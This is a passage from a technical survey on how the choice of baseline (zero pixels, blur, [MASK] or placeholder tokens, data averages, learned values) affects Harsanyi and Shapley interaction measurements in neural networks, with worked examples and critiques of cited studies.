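- **Baseline (0, 0):** the four outputs give 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.
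- **Baseline (0.5, 0.5):** they give 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.

With the baseline (0, 0), the fully masked sample lies below the line and the complete input lies above it. With the baseline (0.5, 0.5), no sample lies below the line, so the four outputs equal those of the plain sum $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. For a baseline $(t, t)$ with $t$ between 0 and 0.5, the interaction is $1 - 2t$, which shrinks steadily as less of the bend lies inside the rectangle. A bend can contribute only if some of the samples lie on each side of it.

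The interaction can be 0 even when the bends are inside the rectangle. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that Shapley-style methods use the model only at points where each variable has its input value or its baseline value, here the four corners. Suppose a network's output is a small spike of height 0.2 at (0.5, 0.5) and 0 near the edges of the square from (0, 0) to (1, 1). For the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the output is 0 at all four corners, so the interaction is 0. Moving the baseline to (0.5, 0.5) changes the interaction to 0 − 0 − 0 + 0.2 = 0.2.

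### Taylor terms around the baseline

A Taylor series writes a smooth function as a sum of powers of the distance from a chosen point. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) use the baseline as that point. Each term is then a constant times powers of the distances $x_i - b_i$, and they group the terms by which variables appear in them.

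For example, take $x_1^2 x_2$ with the baseline (1, 1), and write $d_1 = x_1 - 1$ and $d_2 = x_2 - 1$. Multiplying out gives

$$(1 + d_1)^2 (1 + d_2) = 1 + (2d_1 + d_1^2) + d_2 + (2 d_1 d_2 + d_1^2 d_2).$$

At the input (2, 2), both distances are 1. The terms with only $d_1$ add up to 3, the term with only $d_2$ is 1, and the terms with both add up to 3. These three sums are the Harsanyi interactions. With the baseline (0, 0), the only term is $x_1^2 x_2$, so the pair's interaction is 8 and neither variable has an effect of its own.

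Deng and colleagues prove that this holds in general: $I(S)$ is the sum of all Taylor terms that contain every variable in $S$ and no others. Masking a variable sets its distance from the baseline to zero, which removes every term that contains it. When only the variables in $S$ are kept, the output is therefore the constant plus the terms whose variables all lie in $S$. This is the universal matching property, which only the Harsanyi interactions have.

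Deng and colleagues define the order of a term as its total power, while the order of a Harsanyi interaction is the number of variables in it. The term $d_1^2 d_2$ therefore has order 3 in their sense but belongs to an interaction of order 2.

Other scores divide the same terms and so depend on the same baseline. The Shapley value splits each term equally among its variables, while Integrated Gradients splits it in proportion to their powers. $x_1$ therefore gets half of $d_1^2 d_2$ under the Shapley value and two-thirds under Integrated Gradients. Deng and colleagues describe fourteen scoring methods as ways of dividing such terms.

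The link between interactions and the Taylor series requires the series to add up to the function all the way from the baseline to the input. ReLU networks don't meet this condition because their outputs have sharp bends. Deng and colleagues suggest reasoning about them through softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, but the series for softplus around zero diverges at distances greater than $\pi$. In their proof that interactions become sparse, Ren and colleagues replace the missing derivatives of ReLU networks with differences between outputs, which reflect ReLU units switching on or off. The Harsanyi formula needs no derivatives, so the interactions remain well defined.

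### Three decompositions from functional ANOVA

Fumagalli and colleagues compare a fixed baseline with two ways of drawing the masked values from data and averaging the outputs. They use functional ANOVA, a statistical method that splits a function into a constant, effects of single variables and interactions. They distinguish three value functions:

| Decomposition | Value of S | What fills the masked slots |
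|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $f(x_S, b_{N \setminus S})$ | one fixed set of values |
| Marginal | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{N \setminus S})]$ | values from random rows of the data |
| Conditional | $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ | values from rows that match the kept variables |

The same alternating sum then turns each value function into interactions, so the three decompositions differ only in how they represent absence.

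Suppose that two variables each have mean 0 and variance 1 and follow a joint normal distribution with correlation 0.9. At the input (1, 1), the pair's interaction is:

| Function | Baseline at the mean | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 0 | 0 | −1.8 |
| $x_1 x_2$ | 1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

The conditional decomposition gives the plain sum an interaction of −1.8. If we keep only $x_1 = 1$, the expected value of $x_2$ is 0.9, so the expected output is 1.9. Keeping only $x_2$ also gives 1.9. Keeping both gives 2, so the interaction is 2 − 1.9 − 1.9 + 0 = −1.8. The function only adds the variables, so the negative interaction comes from the data, where each variable largely predicts the other. In the first row, the function ignores $x_2$, but the pair still gets an interaction of −0.9.

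The marginal decomposition gives the product 1.9 instead of 1. Its interaction is always the average of the fixed-baseline interactions we would get by using each row of the data as the baseline in turn. For a product, that average is

$$\mathbb{E}[(x_1 - X_1)(x_2 - X_2)] = (x_1 - \mu_1)(x_2 - \mu_2) + \sigma_{12},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the means and $\sigma_{12}$ is the covariance, here 0.9. The covariance appears because both masked values come from the same row and therefore tend to be high or low together.

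Fumagalli and colleagues prove when the decompositions agree:

- For a linear function, the marginal one equals the baseline one if the baseline is the mean.
- For independent variables, the conditional one equals the marginal one.
- For independent variables and a function built only from sums and products of different variables, without squares or bends, all three agree if the baseline is the mean.

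Even when features are independent, using their mean as the baseline can give a different interaction from averaging over baselines drawn from the data. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and take the ReLU function from before at the input (1, 1). The mean baseline, (0.5, 0.5), gives an interaction of 0. Using each of the four possible data rows as the baseline gives 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the marginal interaction is 0.25. The conditional interaction is also 0.25 because the variables are independent.

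The differences become large when variables are strongly correlated. Fumagalli and colleagues fitted a model to data from a function of three variables and added a fourth variable that the function doesn't use. With correlations of 0.9, the conditional decomposition gave all four variables similarly large effects when each was the only one kept. We can check this with the true function, $2x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 + x_1 x_2 + x_1 x_2 x_3$, which gives effects of about 6.5 for each used variable and 6.4 for the unused one when all four variables equal 1.

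*Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) describes marginal explanations as "true to the model" and conditional ones as "true to the data". Conditional explanations are poorly suited to finding out which inputs a network combines, since they can report an interaction for a variable that the network ignores. But a marginal average mixes values from different rows, so the network has to process combinations that may never occur in real data. A fixed baseline can also create such combinations.

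Another definition, which Hooker proposed in 2007, accounts for correlations between inputs without assigning interactions to a function that only sums the inputs' separate effects. It defines all the components together, under conditions that keep each interaction uncorrelated with the effects of its smaller subsets. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) uses these components as Harsanyi interactions and calculates Shapley values from them. Finding components that meet Hooker's conditions generally takes a lot of computation and requires knowing how the inputs are distributed.

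A fixed baseline also takes less compute, because it needs only one run per masked sample. Fumagalli and colleagues used 512 data rows for their marginal averages. With ten variables, a single input would then need more than 520,000 runs instead of 1,024.

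## Zero pixels, [MASK] tokens and zeroed ReLU feature maps

The product $(x_p - 2)(x_q - 3)$ is zero when $x_p = 2$ or $x_q = 3$, so we can read the baselines 2 and 3 from the formula. We can't do this for an image classifier or a language model, so researchers mostly use conventional baselines: a black, grey or blurred patch, a special token, or a zero activation inside the network.

### Black and average-coloured patches

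Setting a patch's pixels to zero is the simplest way to mask it, but the resulting colour depends on how the images are preprocessed. With raw pixel values, zero is black. Many image pipelines first subtract the average colour of the training images, so zero is that average, typically a brownish grey. Two studies that both report a zero baseline may therefore have used different colours.

The argument for masking with black pixels is that a black image looks empty. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show the main weakness of black using Integrated Gradients. This method multiplies each pixel's score by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no credit for the prediction "killer whale". Masking has the same problem, because blacking out a patch that is already black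 leaves the image unchanged. This happens in practice when Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, mask brain scans with black patches and note that some patches of the scans are already black.

Replacing pixels with the average colour, which Cheng and colleagues name as their image baseline, changes black objects but leaves objects of the average colour unchanged. Replacing each pixel with the value furthest from its own would change every pixel, but it would turn a black whale white and leave its outline intact.

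Zero can also be a strong signal. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a medical model that uses blood sugar, where a level of 0 would be fatal. Suppose the model's risk score is 10 whenever blood sugar is 0, and old age raises the score from 0 to 1 when blood sugar is normal. If blood sugar is masked as 0, the score is 10 at any age, so age has no effect by itself. Age and normal blood sugar then have a pair effect of 1 − 10 − 0 + 10 = 1. This interaction appears only because the baseline is a fatal blood sugar level.

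### Edges that masking adds

A flat patch in the middle of a photograph adds four straight edges. Image networks respond to edges, so the added ones alone can produce interactions.

Take two neighbouring patches of clear sky, and suppose that an edge between them would raise the output by $e$. With both patches kept or both masked, there is no edge on their shared border. With only one masked, there is. The pair effect is

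$$0 - e - e + 0 = -2e.$$

Each patch's borders with the rest of the image cancel out, because whether an edge appears there depends on only one of the two patches. The pair effect is therefore −2e in every context, so averaging over contexts doesn't remove it. The network does respond this way to the masked images, but the original photograph has no such edge. Since only neighbouring patches share a border, this could make neighbours appear to interact more than distant patches do.

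### Blur

A blurred patch roughly keeps the original colours, so its edges are softer. Sturmfels and colleagues find blurring an intuitive way to represent missing information, but note that it favours fine detail, because it changes a patch of fur a lot and a patch of sky hardly at all. Qin and colleagues object that blurring preserves low frequencies, the broad shapes and gradual changes of colour. A network may therefore still recognize a goldfish from an orange blob with no visible scales.

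Blurring a patch leaves some of its information in place, which shrinks large interactions more than small ones. Suppose the output is the product of $k$ patch values, each equal to 1, and blurring reduces a value to $r$. The interaction of all $k$ patches is then $(1-r)^k$. If blurring halves each value, the interaction of two patches falls to 1/4 and that of five patches falls to 1/32. The rest of the output is attributed to smaller sets of patches and a constant. A blurred baseline could therefore make a network look as if it relied on smaller combinations of patches than it does.

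Colour also leaks between patches if the researcher blurs the whole image and copies the masked patches from it. Masking one patch then doesn't remove all trace of it, because some of its colour remains in the blurred patches around it.

### How a network responds to masked images

An empty input should not make the network favor any class. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Back to the Baseline* with images that contained only the baseline. The network still confidently predicted a class for most of the baselines they examined.

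Such a prediction matters because $v(\emptyset)$ appears in every Harsanyi interaction. Suppose the fully masked image gets a score that is too high by 1, while the other 1,023 masked samples of a ten-patch image get sensible scores. All 1,023 interactions then change, with those of odd order falling by 1 and those of even order rising by 1. Allowing OR interactions as well reduces the change to a single OR interaction of −1 among all ten patches.

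Picard and colleagues compared 11 baselines, including single colours, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. They measured how much each baseline lowered the class scores to estimate how much information it removed. They also measured how unnatural the images became, using the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. The existing baselines that removed more information also produced more unnatural images.

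Picard and colleagues found that the unnatural images were the heavily masked ones. When they started from a fully masked image and restored the most important pixels first, about 80% of the evaluation score came from unnatural images. When they started from the complete image and masked pixels, most of the score came from images close to the training data. A Harsanyi interaction between two patches uses only the model's outputs on heavily masked images. The same pair's effect with all other patches present is measured on nearly complete images, so unnatural inputs should affect it less.

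This problem is usually called missingness bias, after *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022). Jain and colleagues found that blacking out pixels shifts predictions towards unrelated classes and makes it harder for a network to use the remaining pixels. LIME scores computed from these outputs were no better than random scores. In an example from Sridhar and colleagues, a network correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, but predicts "healthy" after they mask patches that don't show the tumour.

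Whether such a shift creates interactions depends on how it grows with the number of masked patches. If every masked patch moves the score towards "healthy" by the same amount, the shift adds to the patches' separate effects and creates no interactions. But suppose the score drops by 2 once at least five of ten patches are masked, whatever those patches show. Six patches must then be present to avoid the drop, so each of the 210 sets of six gets a Harsanyi interaction of 2. Each set of seven gets −12, and the interactions keep growing in magnitude with set size, reaching 252 for the set of all ten.

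Sridhar and colleagues correct the shift with MCal, which leaves the network unchanged and learns a linear adjustment, $Wz + b$, of its class scores $z$ so that predictions on masked inputs agree better with those on complete inputs. This improved LIME and SHAP scores on brain scans, and they conclude that the bias is often superficial.

A single adjustment can do less for interactions than this suggests, because the constant $b$ cancels out of every interaction and $W$ only mixes the interactions already present in the class scores. The adjustment therefore can't selectively remove the 210 effects in the example. Sridhar and colleagues also use a separate adjustment for each share of masked inputs, which worked better. This could remove the drop, but badly fitted adjustments could also create new interactions, since the correction now depends on how many patches are masked.

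### Leaving patches out altogether

Vision transformers allow masking without a baseline colour. They cut an image into patches and process each one as a token, so a researcher can leave out the tokens of the masked patches. The interaction formulas still apply because they need only an output $v(S)$ for each set $S$ of kept patches.

Jain and colleagues found that dropping tokens substantially reduces the bias. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows examples of partly masked images that vision transformers still classify correctly when the masked tokens are dropped. ResNet-50 assigns the same images to plausible but wrong categories. It is a convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters and needs a value for every pixel.

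Vision transformers can still show this bias when they discard tokens, although the 2025 paper concludes otherwise. Sridhar and colleagues modified a vision transformer to ignore masked patches and compared how often it predicted each class on complete and masked images, using a measure that is 0 when the frequencies match. On one medical image dataset, ignoring the patches lowered the measure only from 0.170 to 0.150, while filling them with the average colour lowered it to 0.097.

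### Zeros inside the network

Cheng and colleagues name the average colour as their baseline in the main text, but in the appendix they describe setting patches to zero inside the network. They give this as the setting for all their image networks, so they presumably used it for their results.

The networks include VGG-11, VGG-16 and AlexNet, which are convolutional networks. Each layer applies many filters at every position, and a ReLU then turns the negative responses into zeros. The result is a feature map, a grid in which each cell holds the responses of all the filters at that position. The masking works as follows:

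1. Run the image through the network up to the second ReLU in VGG, or the first in AlexNet.
2. Divide the feature map into an 8 by 8 grid of patches.
3. Pick ten patches at random from the central 6 by 6, which excludes the two outermost patches at neither side but only the single ring along the border.
4. For each of the 1,024 combinations, set the masked patches to zero and run the remaining layers.

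The 28 border patches are never masked, and neither are the 26 central patches left out of the draw. Even with "everything masked", 54 of the 64 patches, or 84% of the feature map, keep their values. This keeps the masked samples closer to normal, but it also means that every effect is measured with those 54 patches present. By the recursion property, each measured effect is a sum of $2^{54}$ (about 18 quadrillion) Harsanyi interactions of the full grid.

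Zero is a more natural baseline for ReLU feature maps than for pixels. It means that a filter did not detect its pattern at that position, and later layers routinely receive such zeros. But a patch where every filter outputs zero may still be rare, because some filters respond to plain colours and others come in opposite pairs, so that one is active where its partner is not. Later filters can also respond to the border of the zeroed patch, much as they respond to the edge of a black square.

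A zero can carry information too. Suppose $h$ is the response of a texture-detecting filter, and a later unit computes $\max(0, 1-h)$. This unit is active only where there is little texture, so it detects smooth surfaces. Setting $h$ to zero over a patch of fur removes the evidence of fur and adds evidence of a smooth surface.

Zeroing a patch of the feature map does not completely remove the influence of the pixels beneath it, because some of them also affect neighbouring patches. In VGG-16, each cell after the second ReLU depends on 5 by 5 pixels. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a patch is 28 by 28 cells and depends on 32 by 32 pixels, so the overlap with neighbouring patches is small. For the 32 by 32 images of CIFAR-10, a patch is only 4 by 4 cells but depends on 8 by 8 pixels, four times as many as lie directly beneath it. Most of those pixels still affect the network's output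 through neighbouring patches when the patch is zeroed.

Masking a feature map measures interactions between features instead of pixels. In the earlier example, $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at the input (1, 1), $x_1$ and $x_2$ have an interaction of 1 if they are pixels with baseline 0. If the network computes this function before the masked layer, the result is the value of one cell, and zeroing that cell has an effect of 1 with no interaction. Masking a feature map shows only how the later layers combine features, so its interaction counts are not directly comparable with counts from masked pixels.

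### [MASK] in BERT

BERT was trained to predict hidden words, with a special [MASK] token replacing about 12% of all tokens in its training text. The token is therefore a baseline that was already present in BERT's training data. Cheng and colleagues use it (ID 103 in BERT's vocabulary) to mask ten words per sentence in the input to BERT-Medium, a small version of BERT that they trained to classify film reviews.

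The masked sentences can still be unusual. Masking ten words in a fifteen-word sentence replaces two-thirds of it with [MASK], a far higher share than in BERT's original training. Fine-tuning on film reviews would normally use complete sentences, so the part of the network that classifies sentiment may never have been trained on inputs containing [MASK].

A [MASK] token marks a word for BERT to predict rather than the absence of a word, and the context often makes that word obvious. In "once upon a [MASK]", the missing word is almost certainly "time". If BERT fills it in internally, masking "time" changes the model's output little while the other words are present, but may change it more once they are masked too. The measured interactions then partly reflect how well the words predict each other.

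### What stands in for [MASK] in other language models

Most generative language models learn to predict the next token and have no [MASK] token. Qin and colleagues therefore choose a substitute for each of their 50 models. They prefer the token for unknown words and otherwise use the one for padding, which fills up short texts so that several can be processed together. In practice, this gives six kinds of token:

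| Token in place of a masked word | Models | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| End of text | 24 | most Qwen models, OLMo 2 |
| Unknown word | 9 | Llama-2-7B, Mistral, Mixtral, InternLM2, the first Llama-MoE |
| Padding | 6 | OLMo 1, OLMoE, Qwen2-7B |
| Padding for images | 4 | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B |
| Reserved, with no assigned use | 2 | Llama-3-8B |
| End of turn | 1 | the second Llama-MoE |

The list covers 46 models and omits the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. Some rows include both a base model and its chat version.

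Qin and colleagues object that black and grey patches can give the network unnatural signals, and state that their replacement removes a word's meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts". This is doubtful given the tokens in the table. Llama-2 can spell any unfamiliar text in bytes, so the unknown-word token should hardly ever occur in its training data. A reserved token with no assigned use should be just as rare.

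End-of-text tokens are common in training, but they appear between documents, not in the middle of a question. A model may have learned to ignore the text before such a token when predicting what follows. Suppose that two words, $a$ and then $b$, each add 1 to the output independently. If replacing $b$ with the token makes the model ignore $a$ too, the output with only $a$ kept is 0 instead of 1. The pair effect is then 2 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 1, although the words don't interact. Masking a word could create the same false interaction with every word before it.

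Some evidence suggests that placeholders shift a language model's answers. Sridhar and colleagues replaced words in medical multiple-choice questions with the string "UNKWORDS" and gave the questions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Even after they fine-tuned the model on questions with about half the words replaced, their measure of the shift was 0.170 on one dataset and 0.152 on the other. If they used natural logarithms, 0.17 is about what we would get if one of four equally common answers rose to 52% of all predictions. They didn't test the tokens in the table, but given their result, we can't safely assume that a placeholder is neutral.

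The choice of token also complicates comparisons between models. The Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 32 billion parameters use the end-of-text token, while those with 8 and 14 billion use the image-padding token. A difference between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B could therefore come from the token as well as from model size. Comparing a Qwen3 base model with its instruction-tuned version is safer because both use the same token.

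### Deleting, hiding and neutral words

Deleting a word, one of the methods Sridhar and colleagues compare, avoids the need for a placeholder and leaves a shorter text made only of real words. But deletion also moves the later words forward, which creates new neighbours. For example, deleting "gloved" from "a green gloved hand" leaves the idiom "a green hand". If the score for "beginner" is 4 in that case and 0 otherwise, "green" and "hand" get an interaction of 4 even though the full phrase doesn't contain the idiom, and the three words together get −4.

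Hiding a word from the model's attention stops the model from using it but keeps the other words in their original positions. The model normally ignores padding in the same way. Sridhar and colleagues use this as another comparison method for Llama. It prevents "green" and "hand" from becoming adjacent, but leaves a gap in the position numbers that may have been rare in training. Replacing the word with a padding token without hiding that token is different, because the model can still attend to it.

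Replacing a word with a neutral one keeps the sentence fluent, but no word is neutral in every context. Changing "terrible" to "average" in a review turns strong criticism into faint criticism, so part of the original effect remains, as with a blurred image patch. Nouns and verbs need different replacements, and each replacement adds some meaning of its own. If a researcher chooses a new word for every sentence, the baseline also varies between sentences.

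### Comparing baselines on the same network

Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 methods for scoring individual inputs on ResNet-50 and found that the methods' ranking changed with the baseline. They ranked the methods by how quickly the class score fell when they masked the pixels that each method scored highest. They prove that the ranking can change even in a linear model. Setting pixel $i$ to zero changes the output by its weight times its brightness, while adding noise changes it by the weight times the noise. A bright pixel with a small weight can therefore be important when pixels are set to zero but unimportant when noise is added.

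*TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) tests three baselines for measuring interactions between pairs of atoms in a network that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations. Each atom is an input variable, described by 14 numbers that indicate its element. Masking an atom replaces these numbers with their averages over all atoms in the molecule, with all zeros or with all ones. All ones would mean that the atom is every element at once, which is impossible in a real molecule.

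Their method fits a tensor network, shaped like the molecule, to some of the masked outputs and calculates the scores from it. For each baseline, they used 30 molecules with at most 20 atoms and checked the scores against exact ones from all $2^n$ masked samples. The columns for single atoms and pairs give the cosine similarity between estimated and exact scores:

| Value of masked atoms | Single atoms | Pairs | R² on unseen masks | Standard deviation of outputs |
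|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.997 | 0.868 | 0.953 | 0.20 |
| All zeros | 0.976 | 0.878 | 0.919 | 0.24 |
| All ones | 0.998 | 0.719 | 0.991 | 6.45 |

With a baseline of all ones, the outputs vary about 30 times as much as with the average. The fitted function predicts these outputs best, but its pair scores are the least accurate. A high $R^2$ therefore doesn't guarantee accurate interaction scores, even for a fixed baseline.

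The test doesn't show whether the baselines agree with each other, because Heidari and Rabusseau compare each set of estimates only with exact scores for the same baseline. In the earlier example of a product of two variables, the pair's interaction was 4 with one baseline and −2 with another, and a perfect method would recover both values. The similar figures for the average and zero baselines, 0.868 and 0.878, mean that the method works about equally well for both, whether or not the same atoms interact under both baselines.

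They also compared masking atoms with deleting them from the molecule, this time with at most 14 atoms. The similarity for pairs was 0.991 for masking and 0.886 for deletion. They attribute the lower figure to deletion changing the connections through which the network passes information. Again, each figure measures similarity to the exact scores for the same method, so finding out whether two baselines agree would require comparing the exact pair scores of one molecule under both. For molecules this small, a researcher could do that without a fitted function, using a second set of at most about a million runs.

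## Can the right baseline be learned or averaged away?

Researchers can mask inputs with zeros, blur or a special token, and the choice of baseline could change the interactions they measure. To avoid choosing by hand, they can use an optimizer to find baseline values that suit the network, or fill the masked positions with many values from the data and average the outputs. Some researchers still use a fixed baseline because they consider every explanation a comparison with something.

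### Absence as the state with the fewest interactions

Ren, Zhou and colleagues, who proved that wrong baseline values can split one interaction into many, use the same result in reverse. On their definition, a variable is absent when it takes the value that triggers the fewest salient interactions. The best baseline is then

$$b^* = \arg\min_b \sum_x \#\{S \subseteq N : |I(S \mid x, b)| > \tau\},$$

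where the sum runs over many inputs $x$, and $\tau$ is the threshold above which an interaction counts as salient.

The sum must include many inputs. With only one, the best baseline would be the input itself, because masking would then change nothing. Take the earlier function $w(x_p - 2)(x_q - 3)$ at the input (3, 4). The effects of $x_p$ alone and $x_q$ alone are both 0 with either the baseline (2, 3) or the useless baseline (3, 4). Adding a second input, such as (5, 7), rules out (3, 4) and leaves (2, 3).

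Minimizing this count directly is impractical. Each trial baseline needs all $2^n$ effects for every input, and the count changes only in jumps, so an optimizer that follows slopes has nothing to follow. Ren and colleagues therefore penalize the total size of the low-order effects, since a wrong baseline turns a high-order interaction into lower-order ones. An image has too many low-order sets as well, so they go one step further and penalize

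$$\phi_i^{(m)} = \text{the mean of } v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \text{ over all } S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\} \text{ with } |S| = m$$

for small context sizes $m$. Adding $i$ to a context of $m$ variables can only switch on interactions of order $m + 1$ or less, so small contexts contain only low-order effects. A second version of the penalty takes the absolute value of each difference before averaging, so that positive and negative differences can't cancel. The penalty covers contexts of up to 20% of the variables for images and 50% for tables, and the optimizer estimates it from random samples of contexts.

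The substitute leaves high-order interactions unpenalized, so it favours baselines that move effects into large sets. Also, if a variable adds $w x_i$ to the output, its penalty is proportional to the sum of $|x_i - b_i|$ over the inputs. This sum is smallest when $b_i$ is the median of $x_i$, so minimizing the penalty makes a typical value of the variable count as absent.

The search is practical because one set of values can be used for all inputs to a network. On one graphics card, it took about an hour for a network that predicts income from 12 columns, and 3 hours 44 minutes for a network that classifies the small photographs in CIFAR-10.

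### What is left after masking

To compare baselines on real images, Ren and colleagues divided 20 handwritten digits from MNIST and 20 CIFAR-10 photographs into 8 by 8 patches and masked a random set of patches in each. They then computed

$$R = \text{mean over images of } \frac{\sum_S |I'(S)| - \sum_S |I^{\text{noise}}(S)|}{\sum_S |I(S)|},$$

where $I$ stands for the effects in the original image, $I'$ for those in the masked image and $I^{\text{noise}}$ for those in an image of white noise. They treat a low $R$ as good, because it means that masking removed old interactions and added few new ones.

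| Baseline | R on MNIST | R on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional draws from the data | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The learned baseline scores best on both datasets, by a wide margin on CIFAR-10. But its training already reduced the size of interactions, so a measure of their size favours it. A low $R$ isn't always desirable either. If a dog's eyes and nose stay visible while other patches are masked, the interaction between the eyes and nose should remain, but $R$ counts it as one that masking failed to remove.

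The $R$ value of 1.17 also needs explaining, because $R$ could not exceed 1 if zero were the baseline both for masking the patches and for computing the effects. Masking would then set some effects to 0 and leave the others unchanged. The effects must therefore use a different baseline or be rough estimates, since 64 patches have far too many effects to compute in full.

In a further test, the search for baselines started from images with adversarial perturbations, small changes that make a network misclassify them. The learned baselines moved back towards the unperturbed images, with the distance falling from 2.33 to 0.43 for one MNIST network but only from 1.19 to 1.11 for the CIFAR-10 network. Ren and colleagues count this as a success, which is odd because the baselines are meant to represent absence, and an unperturbed picture of a 7 still shows a 7.

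### Tests with known answers

Artificial functions allow a direct check of learned baselines because the researcher can assign each variable a correct baseline. Ren and colleagues generated 100 functions of variables that are 0 or 1, built from products, powers and sigmoids. They counted a learned value as correct if it was within 0.5 of the assigned one. Between 98.1% and 98.7% of the learned values were correct, depending on the penalty and on whether the search started from 0, 0.5 or 1.

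That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the correct baseline is usually 0. In the 20 functions listed in the appendix, the assigned baseline is 0 for 187 of 217 variables, so always guessing 0 would score 86%. On a set of functions from earlier work, the learned values were correct for 87% to 92% of variables. That covers only 61 of the 92 variables, because Ren and colleagues left out those that interact with nothing and those whose interactions require conflicting baselines.

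They also checked Shapley values on functions made of sums, differences and products, counting a score as correct if it was within 0.01 of the assigned one:

| Baseline | Correct Shapley values |
|---|---|
| Learned | 100% |
| Zero | 82.88% |
| SHAP's draws from the data | 81.25% |
| Mean | 72.63% |
| Conditional draws | 66.00% |

The assigned scores follow from the assigned baselines, so anyone with the right baselines automatically gets 100%. The table therefore tests again whether the baselines were recovered, and gives no separate evidence that the scores describe a function well.

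The last test used a decision tree for each MNIST digit. The tree adds up the brightness of the pixels that are bright in the digit's average image, subtracts a constant $\beta$, multiplies by 40 and applies a sigmoid to get a probability. The learned baseline gave correct Shapley values for 96.84% of pixels, against 92.99% for zero and 92.93% for the mean. Under a second rule, where a pixel also had to be bright in the image itself, the learned baseline had almost no advantage (90.87% against 90.86%).

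Ren and colleagues describe the tree as an AND of its pixels. But they measured the output in log-odds, which undo the sigmoid and leave

$$v = 40\Bigl(\sum_i x_i - \beta\Bigr).$$

This is a plain sum with no interactions, so the test can't show that learned baselines find interactions correctly. With a zero baseline, each of these pixels scores 40 times its brightness, which is exactly what it adds to the sum. The test marks that score as wrong because it assigns every such pixel an equal share of the final log-odds. The tree doesn't use any other pixels, so they score 0 under any fixed baseline, which probably explains why even the weaker baselines get about 93% right.

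### Simplicity in the method and in the answers

The main objection is that simplicity defines both the method's goal and many of the answers used to test it. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that $3.2x_1x_2 + 1.5x_3(x_4 - 1)$ can also be written as

$$3.2x_1x_2 + 1.5x_3x_4 - 1.5x_3.$$

The first form has two interactions and suggests a baseline of 1 for $x_4$, while the second has three terms and suggests 0. They choose the first because it is simpler (Occam's razor), and argue that the simplest set of interactions may capture the essence of how a network reaches its output.

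This choice determines which scores count as errors. One of their functions contains $-1.98x_6(x_4 - 0.94)$, with both variables equal to 1. With a zero baseline, $x_6$ has a Shapley value of +0.87, which they call wrong because the coefficient of $x_6$ is negative. With a baseline of 0.94 for $x_4$, the value is −0.06. But if $x_4$ is 0, changing $x_6$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1.86, so the positive score is an error only if 0.94 is the right value to represent the absence of $x_4$.

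Even if we accept simplicity as the criterion, it doesn't always determine the baseline. For the earlier term $\text{sigmoid}(3x_1x_2 - 3x_3 - 1.5)$, with baselines of 0 for $x_1$ and $x_2$, baselines of 0 and 1 for $x_3$ both give seven non-zero effects across all eight inputs, excluding the constant. The total size of these effects is 2.42 with a baseline of 0 and 1.49 with the assigned baseline of 1, so the assigned baseline is simpler by total size but not by number of effects.

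For a trained network, there is no formula to consult. Ren, Li and colleagues learn baselines to shorten the list of interactions. They start from each variable's mean and allow only small changes, because a value far from the mean might not represent absence. The interactions reproduce all the masked outputs exactly whichever baseline is used, so the researchers compare baselines by sparsity alone. They say that how to define an optimal baseline is an open problem. Later work from the same group mostly returned to conventional baselines. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions* (2024) says that the baseline is usually the variable's mean over different samples.

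Picard and colleagues learn a baseline with a different criterion. They optimize an image until the features entering the network's last layer are all zero, so that only the layer's constants determine the class scores. To keep the image natural, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at its dataset average and adjust only the phases, which determine where light and dark fall. The resulting images differ greatly between networks. These baselines removed more information than the usual ones while staying closer to the training data.

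This criterion applies only to the fully masked image, but interactions also depend on partially masked images. Even if a baseline image looks empty as a whole, a patch of it can look like something when placed in the middle of a photograph.

### Averaging over rows of data

Recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used tool for explaining tree models, use marginal replacement by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). Marginal replacement averages the outputs over random rows of the data.

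*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the resulting Shapley values are averages of those obtained with each row as a fixed baseline. The interactions are averages of the same kind, so opposite effects can cancel. For example, suppose a model computes $x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1 in the data. At the input (0, 0), the pair's interaction is 1 with the baseline (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and −1 with the other two. The average is 0, even though every baseline shows an interaction. Reporting the spread as well as the average would reveal the cancellation without extra model runs.

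Mixing values from different rows also creates inputs that never occur. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, use the product $x_1x_2$ with data in which both variables are 0 half the time and both are 1 otherwise. At the input (1, 1), the choice of replacement changes even the sign of the interaction:

| What fills the masked slots | Neither kept | One kept | Both kept | Interaction |
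|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A random row | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each variable from its own random row | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
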